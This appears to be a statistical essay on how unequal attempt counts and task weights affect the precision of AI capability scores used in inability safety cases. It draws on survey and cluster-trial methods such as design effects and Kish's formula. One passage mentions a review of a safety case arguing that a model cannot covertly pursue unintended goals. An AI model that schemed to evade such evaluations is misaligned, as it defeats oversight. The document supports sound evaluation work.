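# Unequal Attempts and Unequal Task Weights in AI Capability Estimates

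## How a capability score is built from tasks, attempts and weights

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of problems, called tasks, and lets it try each one several times. Each try, called an attempt (or a rollout, trial or epoch), is an independent run that starts fresh and ends in a pass or a fail. The evaluator then combines the passes and failures into one number, the score, which is usually a success rate such as 3 or 40 per cent.

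A common task in cybersecurity tests is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a random string, the flag, inside a target system. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use these exercises in their worked example and note that they are easy to grade because the model either finds the flag or does not. Giving the model one attempt per task would keep the test inexpensive but make the result unreliable. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may find the flag on one attempt and miss it on the next. When the model also uses tools, two attempts can differ for many more reasons. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list several, including plugin errors, slow or rate-limited services, retry rules, time limits, and scoring rules that match answers only loosely.

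### Why a safety argument needs an upper limit

A developer who wants to release a model may argue that it is too weak to do serious harm. This is called an inability argument, and it is one kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence under each claim, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, by Goemans and colleagues, starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It then names particular ways in which the model could pose one, such as helping a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. For each of these, it uses proxy tasks, on which success goes along with success at the real thing, and a threshold that matches the skill of a more capable attacker. If the model scores below the threshold, the claim holds, provided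 that the evaluators chose the tasks and thresholds well and got the model to do its best. According to the paper, evaluators already make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

A model can score below a threshold even when its true success rate is above it, because the score is partly luck. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 5 per cent and the model passes 3 attempts in 100. A model with a true rate of 6 per cent would pass three or fewer about one time in seven, even if all the attempts were independent. Showing that a model is below the threshold therefore requires an upper limit, which is the highest true success rate still reasonably compatible with the results, by convention at 95 per cent confidence. Two tests can produce the same score but very different upper limits, depending on how much information their attempts provide.

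The upper limit covers only one step in an inability argument. The AI Security Institute expects confidence in these arguments to fall as results approach the threshold, partly because evaluators will be less sure that the tasks represent the risky capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team of six, examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind's evidence came from proxy tasks for stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers asked how strongly the results supported the claim of inability, and some of their sharpest criticism concerned the step from tasks to harm. Harm can occur without stealth, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024. Better statistics cannot fix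 that step, but they can keep the evaluator from basing it on an upper limit that is too low.

### The score and the ten-task log

Number the tasks i = 1 to K. Let n_i be the attempt count, the number of scored attempts on task i, and let N be the total over all tasks. Let p_i be the success rate on task i, its successes divided by n_i. A score that averages over tasks then has the form

score = W_1 p_1 + W_2 p_2 + … + W_K p_K

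where W_i is the task weight, the share of the final score that task i receives. The shares add to 1. Dividing a task's weight by its attempt count, W_i / n_i, gives the attempt weight, which is what each single run contributes.

Evaluators often choose the weights without noticing. An evaluator who divides total successes by total attempts has set W_i = n_i / N, because the n_i in the weight cancels the n_i in the task's success rate. This gives the pooled success rate, in which a task counts in proportion to its attempts. An evaluator who averages the tasks' success rates has set W_i = 1 / K, which gives the task-averaged success rate. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) score models this way on programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. The two rates are identical when every task has the same number of attempts, but they can differ when the counts are unequal.

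In a ten-task example, the evaluators planned 10 attempts on each task, 100 in all. They completed all 10 attempts on four tasks, 5 on each of another four and 2 on each of the remaining two, for a total of N = 64.

| Tasks | Attempts completed on each | Task weight, pooled rate | Task weight, task-averaged rate | Attempt weight, task-averaged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 10 | 0.156 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
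| 5–8 | 5 | 0.078 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 9–10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Pooling gives each of the first four tasks five times the influence of task 9 or task 10. Task-averaging gives all ten tasks equal influence, so one attempt on task 9 affects the score as much as five attempts on task 1.

The gap between the two rates can be large. Suppose the model passes one of its two attempts on each of tasks 9 and 10 and fails everything else. The pooled rate is 2 out of 64, or 3.1 per cent, and the task-averaged rate is 10 per cent. If the threshold is 5 per cent, the choice of average decides whether the score is under it. If the two successes had instead come from task 1, the pooled rate would still be 3.1 per cent but the task-averaged rate would be 2 per cent, so neither rate is always the more cautious choice.

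Neither rate reflects how much a task matters. An evaluator may think that two of the ten tasks represent the steps an attacker would find hardest to do without, and may want those tasks to count for more. The example's second set of weights gives 0.30 to each of two such threat-critical tasks and 0.05 to each of the other eight. The example doesn't specify which two tasks are critical, because the score depends on that choice. If they are tasks 9 and 10, the same two successes produce a score of 30 per cent, and each attempt on those tasks has a weight of 0.15, thirty times the weight of an attempt on task 1. If they are two of the first eight tasks, the score falls to 5 per cent.

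Goemans and colleagues warn that a combined score may not represent the full breadth of real-world capability, because abilities interact. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly on. The same temptation applies to choosing weights, which is a good reason to set them before anyone sees a result.

The unequal attempts and weights in the example have ordinary causes. Evaluators stop some tasks early, to save money or because the outcome looks clear. Stopping based on the results so far can bias the score as well as reduce the number of attempts. Other attempts crash or never return a verdict. Zhou and colleagues, for example, got no response to five GPT-4.1 requests for one problem, out of 16,000 requests in all, and dropped that problem for every model to keep the counts equal. Evaluators choose unequal weights deliberately,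 and these weights reduce precision even when no attempt is missing.

### Variance, and what repeated attempts are worth

If the evaluators ran the whole test again, the score would differ somewhat. Variance measures this variation as the average squared distance between repeated scores and their mean. Its square root is the standard error, which is in the same units as the score. For N independent attempts that count equally and succeed with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) / N. With p at 5 per cent and N at 100, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points.

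Repeated attempts on one task give less information than that formula assumes. If a task suits the model, most attempts on it will pass, and by the tenth the evaluator is mainly confirming that the task suits the model. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strong this effect is. It is the correlation between two attempts on the same task, when the tasks are drawn from a larger population. It is also the share of the variance in single attempts that comes from differences between tasks; the rest comes from inconsistency on the same task. ρ is 0 when every task is equally hard for the model, and 1 when the model either always passes or always fails any given task, so that a second attempt adds no information.

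Survey statisticians worked out the consequences decades ago, because they interview several households in one district to save on travel, and neighbours resemble one another. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, trace the term "design effect" to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent, equally weighted observations would give. The sample size divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would have been just as precise. For K tasks with n attempts on each,

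design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

effective sample size = Kn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Each attempt shares its task with n − 1 others, and each of those adds ρ to the factor that multiplies the variance, making it 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The same factor appears in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) for coding tasks and replicate runs.

If ρ is 0.3, the planned test of ten tasks with ten attempts each has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The hundred attempts are then equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the standard error at a 5 per cent success rate rises from 2.2 to 4.2 percentage points. Running a hundred attempts on each task, a thousand in all, would raise the effective sample size only to about 33. More attempts cannot raise it above K / ρ, which is 33.3 here, so any further increase requires more tasks.

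Real data show the same ceiling. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

The value 0.3 is illustrative and probably low for AI tests, although in household surveys ρ is near zero for many variables and often only 0.03 to 0.05 for others. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, under each of two prompts, and found values from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 per cent of problems. Mustahsan and colleagues found values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use. The lowest came from GPT-4o with web search on the hardest questions,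 where it answered 6.6 per cent correctly. This is the closest case to an inability argument, in which the model mostly fails, but it covers only one model on 26 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and its variances imply a ρ of one third. If ρ were 0.744 instead, the planned hundred attempts would be worth 13 independent ones.

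Whether ρ matters depends on whether the evaluator is making a claim about the ten tasks themselves or about the wider class of tasks they stand for. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards institute's work on evaluation statistics, calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Under the first, the fixed-task reading, some tasks are harder than others, but a repeat of the test would use the same ones, so the only randomness is between attempts and ρ does not enter. Under the second, a different ten tasks would have produced a different score, and ρ accounts for that extra uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues calculated an interval that treats all of a model's runs as independent, and found it about 2 times too narrow for a claim about new problems and about 2 times too wide for a claim about the 99 they had used. An inability argument usually needs the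 second reading, since an attacker will not keep to the evaluator's list. However, treating the tasks as a random sample is an idealisation. Zhou and colleagues concede that their own problems were the most recent ones on a public website, not a random draw, and ten tasks that an evaluator picks by hand for their relevance to a threat are even further from random.

The equal-count formula also needs a single n, and the ten-task log has three: 10, 5 and 2.

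## What unequal attempt counts do to precision

Putting the average attempt count into the equal-count formula somewhat overstates the information in the ten-task log, and for some plausible tests it overstates the information more than twofold. The log averages 6.4 attempts per task, so with ρ at 0.3 this method gives a design effect of 1 + 5.4 × 0.3 = 2.62, which makes the 64 attempts equivalent to 24.4 independent ones. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, addresses the same problem for language models that classify texts, where some people have written more of the texts than others. She calls the substitution a reasonable approximation and credits it to Kish.

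Suppose for now that the attempt counts are unrelated to the results, because the evaluators ran out of money or machine time at points that did not depend on whether the model was passing.

### The variance of a weighted score

If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, a single attempt on a randomly chosen task has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate over the population of tasks. Differences between tasks contribute ρσ² of this variance, and the model's inconsistency across attempts at the same task contributes the other (1 − ρ)σ².

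Now average the n_i attempts on task i. Every one of them faces the same task, so averaging does nothing to the first part. It divides the second part by n_i:

variance of p_i = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n_i]

*The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (Kerry and Bland, 1998) presents the same sum for medical researchers, adding the variance between groups of patients to the variance within a group divided by the group's size.

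Multiplying a task's success rate by its weight W_i multiplies its variance by W_i². If the tasks are independent draws from the population, their variances add up, so, with Σ standing for the sum over all tasks,

variance of the score = σ² × Σ W_i² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n_i]

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective sample size.

With ρ at 0.3, the bracket equals 0.37 for a task with ten attempts, 0.44 for one with five and 0.65 for one with two. The task with two attempts is less than twice as noisy as the task with ten, because most of the uncertainty about the wider population comes from which tasks the evaluator happened to pick. The formula holds for any fixed weights, including weights that reflect a task's importance to the threat.

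### Pooled, task-averaged and minimum-variance scores

The pooled rate has W_i = n_i / N. Put that into the formula, multiply by N, and the design effect is

design effect (pooled) = 1 + (Σ n_i² / N − 1) ρ

This is the equal-count formula with Σ n_i² / N in place of n. For the log, Σ n_i² / N is (4 × 100 + 4 × 25 + 2 × 4) / 64 = 508 / 64 = 7.94. If you pick one of the 64 attempts at random, its task has 7.94 attempts on average. This is higher than the mean of 6.4 attempts per task because a random attempt is more likely to come from a task with many attempts. Σ n_i² / N is also the weighted cluster size b* for the pooled rate, and b* becomes important when task weights are unequal too.

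The coefficient of variation (CV) of the attempt counts, their standard deviation divided by their mean, expresses the same quantity:

Σ n_i² / N = n̄ (1 + CV²)

where n̄ is the average count. The log's counts have a standard deviation of 3.14, so the CV is 0.49 and CV² is 0.24. The identity needs the standard deviation that divides by K. Many spreadsheet functions divide by K − 1 by default, which would give 0.27 here. The design effect is 1 + 6.94 × 0.3 = 3.08, and the 64 attempts are worth 20.8 independent ones.

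The task-averaged rate has W_i = 1 / K, which reduces the formula to

variance (task-averaged) = (σ² / K) [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n_h]

Here n_h is the harmonic mean of the counts, the reciprocal of the average of 1 / n_i. For the log, n_h is 4.55, well below the ordinary mean, because two tasks have only two attempts each. A task-averaged score has the same precision as one from ten tasks with 4.55 attempts each, and its effective sample size is 22.0.

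Neither choice gets the most out of the data. To find the best weights, imagine moving a sliver of weight from one task to another. The move lowers the variance unless the product of weight and variance is already the same for both tasks, so the best weight for each task is proportional to one over its variance:

W_i proportional to n_i / (1 + (n_i − 1) ρ)

The right-hand side is the task's own effective sample size, and the effective sample size of the whole score is the sum of these over the tasks. In the log, a task with ten attempts contributes 2.70, a task with five contributes 2.27 and a task with two contributes 1.54. The total over all tasks is 23.0. The resulting weights are 0.118, 0.099 and 0.067. Pooled weights range from 0.156 to 0.031, and each new weight lies between the task's pooled weight and the equal weight of 0.10.

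Even these weights give an effective sample size below the 24.4 calculated from the average count. Each extra attempt adds less to a task's effective sample size than the one before, so ten tasks with uneven counts yield less than ten tasks with the same total spread evenly. The average-count shortcut therefore overstates precision whenever the counts differ, unless ρ is 0 or 1. At a true success rate of 5 per cent, the shortcut gives the log a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, while the pooled rate's standard error is 4.8.

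The ranking of the estimators depends on ρ. The table gives the effective sample size of the log's 64 attempts at five values of ρ, including 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems.

| ρ | Pooled | Task-averaged | Minimum-variance | Average count in the equal-count formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 45.5 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 0.1 | 37.8 | 33.6 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
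| 0.3 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 24.4 |
| 0.744 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When ρ is 0, every attempt is equally informative, so the minimum-variance weights are the pooled weights. Task-averaging is less precise because it gives a task with two attempts as much weight as a task with ten. When ρ is 1, the log holds only ten pieces of information, one per task. Task-averaging weights them equally, while pooling loses precision by giving some five times the weight of others.

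For this log, pooling and task-averaging are equally precise when ρ is about 0.21. All the values that Zhou and colleagues and Mustahsan and colleagues reported are higher. For a test like theirs with attempt counts like the log's, task-averaging therefore gives the more precise score. At a ρ of 0.744, the minimum-variance weights improve on task-averaging by less than 1 per cent.

On the fixed-task reading, ρ drops out and task i adds W_i² p_i(1 − p_i) / n_i to the variance, where p_i is now the task's true success rate. If all ten tasks had the same true rate, the effective sample sizes would be those in the top row. Tasks with few attempts account for a larger share of the variance on this reading. Tasks 9 and 10 would contribute 45 per cent of the variance of the task-averaged score, compared with 29 per cent when ρ is 0.3 and the claim extends to the population of tasks.

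### What medical trials found

Statisticians developed these formulas for cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole groups of people, such as all the patients of one general practice, to treatment or control. A cluster corresponds to a task and a patient to an attempt. Clusters differ in their number of patients, as tasks differ in their number of attempts.

*Unequal cluster sizes for trials in English and Welsh general practice* (Kerry and Bland, 2001) used the patient lists of practices in 1997 to compare equal weights, weights proportional to cluster size and minimum-variance weights. The minimum-variance weights beat equal weights most clearly when clusters were small, and beat size weights most clearly when clusters were large. Equal weights don't account for the term (1 − ρ) / n_i in the variance formula, which dominates when there are few patients per cluster. Size weights don't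 account for the constant ρ, which dominates when there are many.

They also found that under size weights a trial's power, its probability of detecting an effect that exists, can fall as it recruits more patients to its large clusters. Extra attempts can likewise reduce precision in the ten-task log. With ρ at 0.3, an eleventh attempt on task 1 would lower the effective sample size of the pooled rate from 20.8 to 20.7. As a rule of thumb, an extra attempt on a task makes the pooled rate less precise once the task's count exceeds Σ n_i² / N by more than (1 − ρ) / 2ρ, which puts the limit at about nine attempts here. The extra attempt adds a little information, but pooling also gives more weight to a task that already had too much.

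Trial planners seldom know each cluster's size in advance, so Eldridge, Ashby and Kerry (2006) extended the earlier work with a version that needs only the mean and CV of the sizes, the same 1 + (n̄(1 + CV²) − 1)ρ that the pooled rate obeys. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials*, a review of 79 papers, that planners need not adjust for unequal sizes when the CV is below 0.23. Below that threshold, the variance grows by about 5 per cent at worst, because unequal sizes multiply the design effect by at most 1 + CV². The log's CV of 0.49 is more than double the threshold, and the pooled rate's variance is 18 per cent higher than equal counts would give.

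Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, describe the CV formula as an overestimate for most analyses of individual patients' data. These analyses usually fit a statistical model that weights clusters in roughly the minimum-variance way, so they lose less precision than the size-weighted formula predicts. The overestimate can be large. *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* examined *stepped-wedge* trials, where clusters switch to the treatment in successive waves. It found that corrections based on equal or size weights required 1.7 to 9.3 times the usual sample when sizes varied a lot. Some of the resulting trials had over 99 per cent power, far more than they needed.

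For a task-averaged score, however, the formula is conservative only if ρ is high enough. At a ρ of 0.1, it gives the log an effective sample size of 37.8 independent attempts, but a task-averaged score has only 33.6. *Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes* (Guittet, Ravaud and Giraudeau, 2006) reports a similar effect in trials, where planning for equal weights required much larger samples than planning for minimum-variance weights, particularly when the intraclass correlation was small.

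The best-known reassurance comes from Van Breukelen, Candel and Berger (2007), in *Relative efficiency of unequal versus equal cluster sizes*. They concluded that varying cluster sizes rarely cost more than 10 per cent of a trial's efficiency, and that 11 per cent more clusters make up for it. Efficiency here is the effective sample size relative to a trial of equal-sized clusters with the same total. Their approximation puts the loss at

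loss = CV² × λ(1 − λ), where λ = n̄ / (n̄ + (1 − ρ) / ρ)

λ is the share of the variance in a typical task's observed success rate that reflects real differences between tasks. The product λ(1 − λ) can never exceed one quarter, so the loss never exceeds CV² / 4 under the approximation, whatever ρ may be. For the log that is 6.0 per cent. The exact loss under minimum-variance weights at a ρ of 0.3 is 5.9 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent for task-averaging and 15 per cent for pooling.

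### Does the reassurance hold for capability tests?

The trials behind that 10 per cent figure differ from capability tests. Zhan and colleagues note that this line of work mainly covered mean cluster sizes of 20 to 55 and CVs of 0.07 to 0.80. *The Effect of Cluster Size Variability on Statistical Power in Cluster-Randomized Trials* (Lauer, Kleinman and Reich, 2015) used a CV of 1.5 as its extreme case, about twice the largest in the earlier papers it cites, and intraclass correlations no higher than 0.2. Capability tests often have fewer attempts per task than these trials had participants per cluster, and their intraclass correlations start at about 0.2.

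Suppose an evaluator runs five attempts on each of ten tasks and then, as planned from the start, 45 more on each of two tasks to study them closely. The counts now differ tenfold, the total is 140 and the CV is 1.29. With ρ at 0.3, the original 50 attempts were equivalent to 22.7 independent ones. After the extra 90, the pooled rate is equivalent to only 11.8, about half the information from nearly three times as many attempts. The task-averaged rate is equivalent to 24.1 and the minimum-variance score to 24.6. The extra attempts therefore add almost nothing to an estimate of the average over tasks, and they make it less precise if the evaluator pools them.

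The average-count shortcut gives an effective sample size of 28.6 for the same test. An evaluator who used it with the pooled rate would report a standard error of 4.1 percentage points at a 5 per cent success rate, when the true figure is 6.3. Anglin's simulations are not evidence against this, because their counts varied too little to test it much. In one set, people contributed 30 texts on average with a standard deviation of 5, and in the other about 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The CVs are therefore about 0.17 and 0.33, which raise the design effect by only 2 or 3 per cent at her intraclass correlation of about 0.1.

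So the reassurance depends on the estimator. In the tenfold example, the minimum-variance score loses 14 per cent against equal counts and the task-averaged score 16 per cent, a little worse than the trial literature's 10 per cent. *The impact of varying cluster size in cross-sectional stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* reports a similar loss in a design of similar scale, an average of 12 per cent for 12 clusters with a CV of 1.25. The loss shrinks at the higher intraclass correlations typical of AI tests. With ρ at 0.744, both scores lose only about 3 per cent in the tenfold example, because one attempt already provides most of the information available from a task. The pooled rate instead loses more as ρ rises, from 59 per cent at 0.3 to 62 per cent at 0.744, where its 140 attempts give only as much precision as five independent ones.

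Guittet and colleagues also found that severe imbalance reduced power while mild imbalance did not. Distributing patients at random across the clusters made no difference, but putting 80 per cent of the patients into 20 per cent of the clusters lowered power, most of all with few clusters or a high intraclass correlation. In one case with ten clusters per arm, the chance of missing a real effect rose from the intended 20 per cent to 38 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm rose from 5 to 9 per cent. In another, a trial designed for 80 per cent power had 77 per cent power when one cluster in ten supplied half the patients and 54 per cent when it supplied nine-tenths, though the intraclass correlation was only 0.005.

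The range of the counts is a poor guide to how much unequal counts affect precision. In *Cluster randomized trials utilizing primary care electronic health records*, one trial had practices with between 811 and 16,984 eligible patients, a 21-fold range, and its CV was 0.53. The ten-task log has a fivefold range and nearly the same CV. An evaluator should compute the CV or, better, put the actual counts into the variance formula, which has only one term per task.

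With few tasks, the usual 95 per cent interval also tends to be too narrow, whatever weights the evaluator chooses. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which assumes that she knows the standard error well, and ten tasks are too few for that. Anglin applied a correction that shrinks the effective sample size according to the number of independent groups. In her simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals contained the true value 93.0 per cent of the time without the correction and 94.7 per cent with it. For ten tasks, the correction multiplies the effective sample size by 0.75, which reduces the log's pooled figure from 20.8 to 15.6.

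### When the counts follow the difficulty of the tasks

The discussion so far has assumed that the choice of weights affects only precision. This is valid if a task's attempt count is unrelated to its difficulty, because any set of weights that adds to 1 then gives an estimate of the same average success rate. Often the two are related, even when evaluators fix the counts before seeing any results. Hard tasks may take the model hours, so evaluators schedule fewer attempts on them. Or evaluators may expect successes on hard tasks to be rare and schedule more attempts to improve the chance of seeing one.

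Survey and trial statisticians use the term *informative cluster size*, which *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* defines as a relation between a cluster's size and its average outcome. *Relative efficiencies of two stage sampling schemes* distinguishes the average over all individuals from the average of the cluster means, and the two differ when size is informative. Both can be worth knowing for patients grouped by medical practice, since a large practice treats more people. But the average over all attempts means very little, because the evaluator decided how many to run on each task.

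Suppose the evaluators gave the log's first four tasks ten attempts each because they were the hardest, with a true success rate of 1 per cent. The next four have a true rate of 4 per cent, and the last two, with two attempts each, have a true rate of 16 per cent. Over many repetitions of the test, the task-averaged score would centre on 5.2 per cent, above a threshold of 5 per cent. The minimum-variance score, with ρ taken as 0.3, would centre on 4.2 per cent and the pooled rate on 2.9 per cent, both below the threshold. Adding attempts in the same proportions would not bring the pooled rate closer to 5.2 per cent, because it weights each task by the number of attempts the evaluators gave it. If the hard tasks had received the fewest attempts, the minimum-variance score and the pooled rate would both have been too high, which is at least the cautious direction for an inability argument.

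This affects trials less because they estimate a treatment's effect, which the standard model assumes is the same in every cluster, so changing the weights does not change the quantity being estimated. Guittet and colleagues found no important bias from unequal cluster sizes, but in their simulations a cluster's size was unrelated to its patients' outcomes. A capability test, by contrast, measures a level of performance, which varies a great deal from task to task.

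For this log, the minimum-variance weights add little precision to offset that risk. At a ρ of 0.3 and a 5 per cent success rate, they reduce the standard error of the task-averaged score from 4.6 to 4.5 percentage points, but in the example above they change the score by one point. They also require a value for ρ, which is hard to estimate well from ten tasks. Estimating it from the same test lets the results influence the weights.

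## What unequal task weights do to precision

Minimum-variance weights make a score more precise but give the evaluator less control over what it measures. Threat weights make the score follow the tasks that matter most, but they increase its random error because they concentrate the score on fewer tasks. With weights of 0.30 on each of the two critical tasks and 0.05 on each of the rest, 60 per cent of the score depends on two tasks. Kish published a formula for this loss of precision in *Survey Sampling* (1965) and returned to it in a 1992 article on weighting. The formula needs only the weights, so evaluators can easily apply it even in situations where it gives the wrong answer.

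### Kish's formula

Take n independent observations, each with variance σ², and give observation j the weight w_j. The weighted mean is Σ w_j y_j / Σ w_j. Weights enter the variance as squares, as they did for the tasks' success rates, so

variance of the weighted mean = σ² × Σ w_j² / (Σ w_j)²

With equal weights the variance would be σ² / n. Dividing one by the other gives

Kish weighting effect = n Σ w_j² / (Σ w_j)²

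Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by n² makes the top the average of the squared weights and the bottom the square of the average weight. The average of the squares of any set of numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance. The fraction therefore equals 1 plus the ratio of the weights' variance to the square of their average, which is 1 + CV², where CV is that of the weights. As with the attempt counts, the standard deviation in this CV must be calculated by dividing by n, not n − 1. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the result, so the weights don't need to add to 1.

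Kalton and colleagues give the example of a country with 80 per cent of its population in one region and 20 per cent in another. A survey interviews 1,000 people in each region to describe both equally well. For a national average, each person in the large region must count four times as much as a person in the small one. The weighting effect is 1.36, so the 2,000 interviews are only as precise as 1,471 equally weighted ones.

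They also tabulate the effect for two groups with different ratios of weights. It is greatest when each group holds half of the total weight, reaching 1.13 for a ratio of 2, 1.56 for a ratio of 4, 3.03 for a ratio of 10 and 5.51 for a ratio of 20. These figures are also the maximum for any number of groups, because the effect cannot exceed (r + 1)² / 4r when the heaviest weight is r times the lightest. If no task counts more than twice as much as another, unequal weights raise the variance by at most an eighth. The threat weights in the example have a ratio of 6, so the effect is at most 2.04.

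### Counting tasks and counting attempts

The n in Kish's formula can stand for tasks or for attempts, and the two choices can give very different answers. If tasks are the observations, the weights are the task weights W_i, which add to 1, so the design effect is K Σ W_i². For the threat weights, that is 10 × (2 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.0025) = 2.0. These weights have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so their CV is 1, and 1 + CV² also gives 2.0. The effective number of tasks is therefore 10 / 2.0 = 5. It can also be calculated directly as 1 / Σ W_i², which equals K when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single task has all the weight.

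If attempts are the observations, each of task i's n_i attempts has weight W_i / n_i, and the effect becomes N Σ W_i² / n_i. The table gives both effects for the log's 64 attempts. For the threat weights, the attempt-level effect depends on which two tasks are critical.

| Score | Task-level effect | Effective number of tasks | Attempt-level effect | Effective number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
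| Pooled | 1.24 | 8.1 | 1.00 | 64.0 |
| Task-averaged | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.41 | 45.5 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 10 attempts each | 2.00 | 5.0 | 1.47 | 43.5 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 5 attempts each | 2.00 | 5.0 | 2.59 | 24.7 |
| Threat weights, critical tasks have 2 attempts each | 2.00 | 5.0 | 5.95 | 10.8 |

The task-averaged score loses precision only at the attempt level, and the pooled score only at the task level. With threat weights, the effect at the attempt level depends on which tasks are critical. It is nearly as low as for the task-averaged score when they are among the four tasks with ten attempts, and more than four times as high when they are tasks 9 and 10.

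In the variance formula with ρ, the variance from differences between tasks is multiplied by Σ W_i² (the task-level effect), and the variance from inconsistency on the same task is multiplied by Σ W_i² / n_i (the attempt-level effect). The task-level effect matters for claims about a wider class of tasks, and more so when ρ is high. On the fixed-task reading, only the attempt-level effect remains. Running more attempts can reduce the attempt-level effect but not the task-level one, because more attempts don't change the weights of the ten tasks.

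If tasks 9 and 10 are the critical ones and every task has a 5 per cent success rate, the standard error on the fixed-task reading is 6.6 percentage points. Dividing the log's 64 attempts by the task-level effect, an easy mistake, would give 32 attempts and a standard error of 3.9 points. The mistake would not change the result if all ten tasks had ten attempts, because the two effects would then both be 2.0.

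### Where threat weights come from

Survey weights have an agreed meaning. Haziza and Beaumont's *Construction of Weights in Surveys* defines the basic weight of a sampled unit as the inverse of its probability of being in the sample, so a household with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection represents a thousand households. Threat weights record a judgement about which tasks matter, so they cannot be derived from a sampling plan. The weights of 0.30 and 0.05 are invented for the example. An evaluator could set real weights in several ways, and the choice largely determines how much precision is lost.

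One way to set weights is to follow the steps of an attack. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an unaided attacker succeeds at step A nine times in ten but at step B only once in ten. The attacker completes both 9 per cent of the time. Perfect help with step A would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 1 percentage point, and perfect help with step B would raise it to 90 per cent, a gain of 81 points. If the evaluator weights tasks by these gains, a step B task should count 81 times as much as a step A task. With two tasks for B and eight for A, the effective number of tasks is 2.2. Weights that come from a model of the attack can therefore be much more unequal than weights an evaluator might think reasonable.

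The same example shows a limit of weighted averages, which let success on some tasks offset failure on others even when an attack needs every step. A model that always passes the eight light tasks and never passes the two critical ones scores 40 per cent under the threat weights, although it would fail at steps the attack depends on.

Expert ratings give less unequal weights. If a panel rates each task from 1 to 5 and the evaluator uses the ratings as weights, the ratio of the heaviest to the lightest is at most 5, and Kish's design effect is at most 1.8. Ten tasks then count as at least 5.6 equally weighted tasks. The rating scale, which the evaluator may have picked for convenience, sets that limit. A scale from 1 to 100 would allow much larger losses of precision with the same tasks and experts.

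The evaluator could also weight each task by the harm an attacker with that capability might cause. Estimates of harm can differ by factors of ten or a hundred between scenarios. If one of ten tasks has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective number of tasks is 1.2, and the evaluator is essentially reporting the result of a single task.

All three methods produce uncertain weights, but Kish's formula treats the weights as known constants. If a different panel had given each critical task a weight of 0.25, the log with one pass on each of tasks 9 and 10 would have scored 25 per cent instead of 30. The standard error does not account for this difference. Evaluators can estimate its size by recalculating the score under each expert's own weights and reporting the range.

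If each kind of harm has its own threshold, as in the AI Security Institute's template, the evaluator does not have to weigh one kind against another but still has to combine the tasks within each kind.

### When weight and difficulty go together

Kish's derivation uses a single σ² for every observation. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, adds that the formula assumes the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome, in which case an unweighted estimate would do as well or better. Kish called such weights haphazard. In a capability test, the formula is therefore most reliable when threat weights make no difference to the expected score. If the AI model is just as good at the critical tasks as at the others, the evaluator could average all ten equally and get the same expected score with less noise. Evaluators use threat weights because the model may be better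 or worse at the critical tasks, and if it is, the formula's condition fails.

Kalton and colleagues show where the condition enters by starting from a stratified survey, which divides the population into groups (strata) and samples each one separately. The variance of the estimate is Σ W_i² S_i² / n_i, where S_i² is the variance within stratum i. If strata are tasks and the people interviewed are attempts, this is the variance on the fixed-task reading, with S_i² equal to p_i(1 − p_i). Kalton and colleagues then assume that every stratum has the same variance and the same mean, which reduces the expression to Kish's formula at the attempt level. They consider equal variances the more critical assumption. It is often reasonable for household surveys that oversample small regions. For pass-or-fail attempts, however, two tasks with different success rates have equal variances only if the rates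 add up to 100 per cent, such as 2 and 98 per cent.

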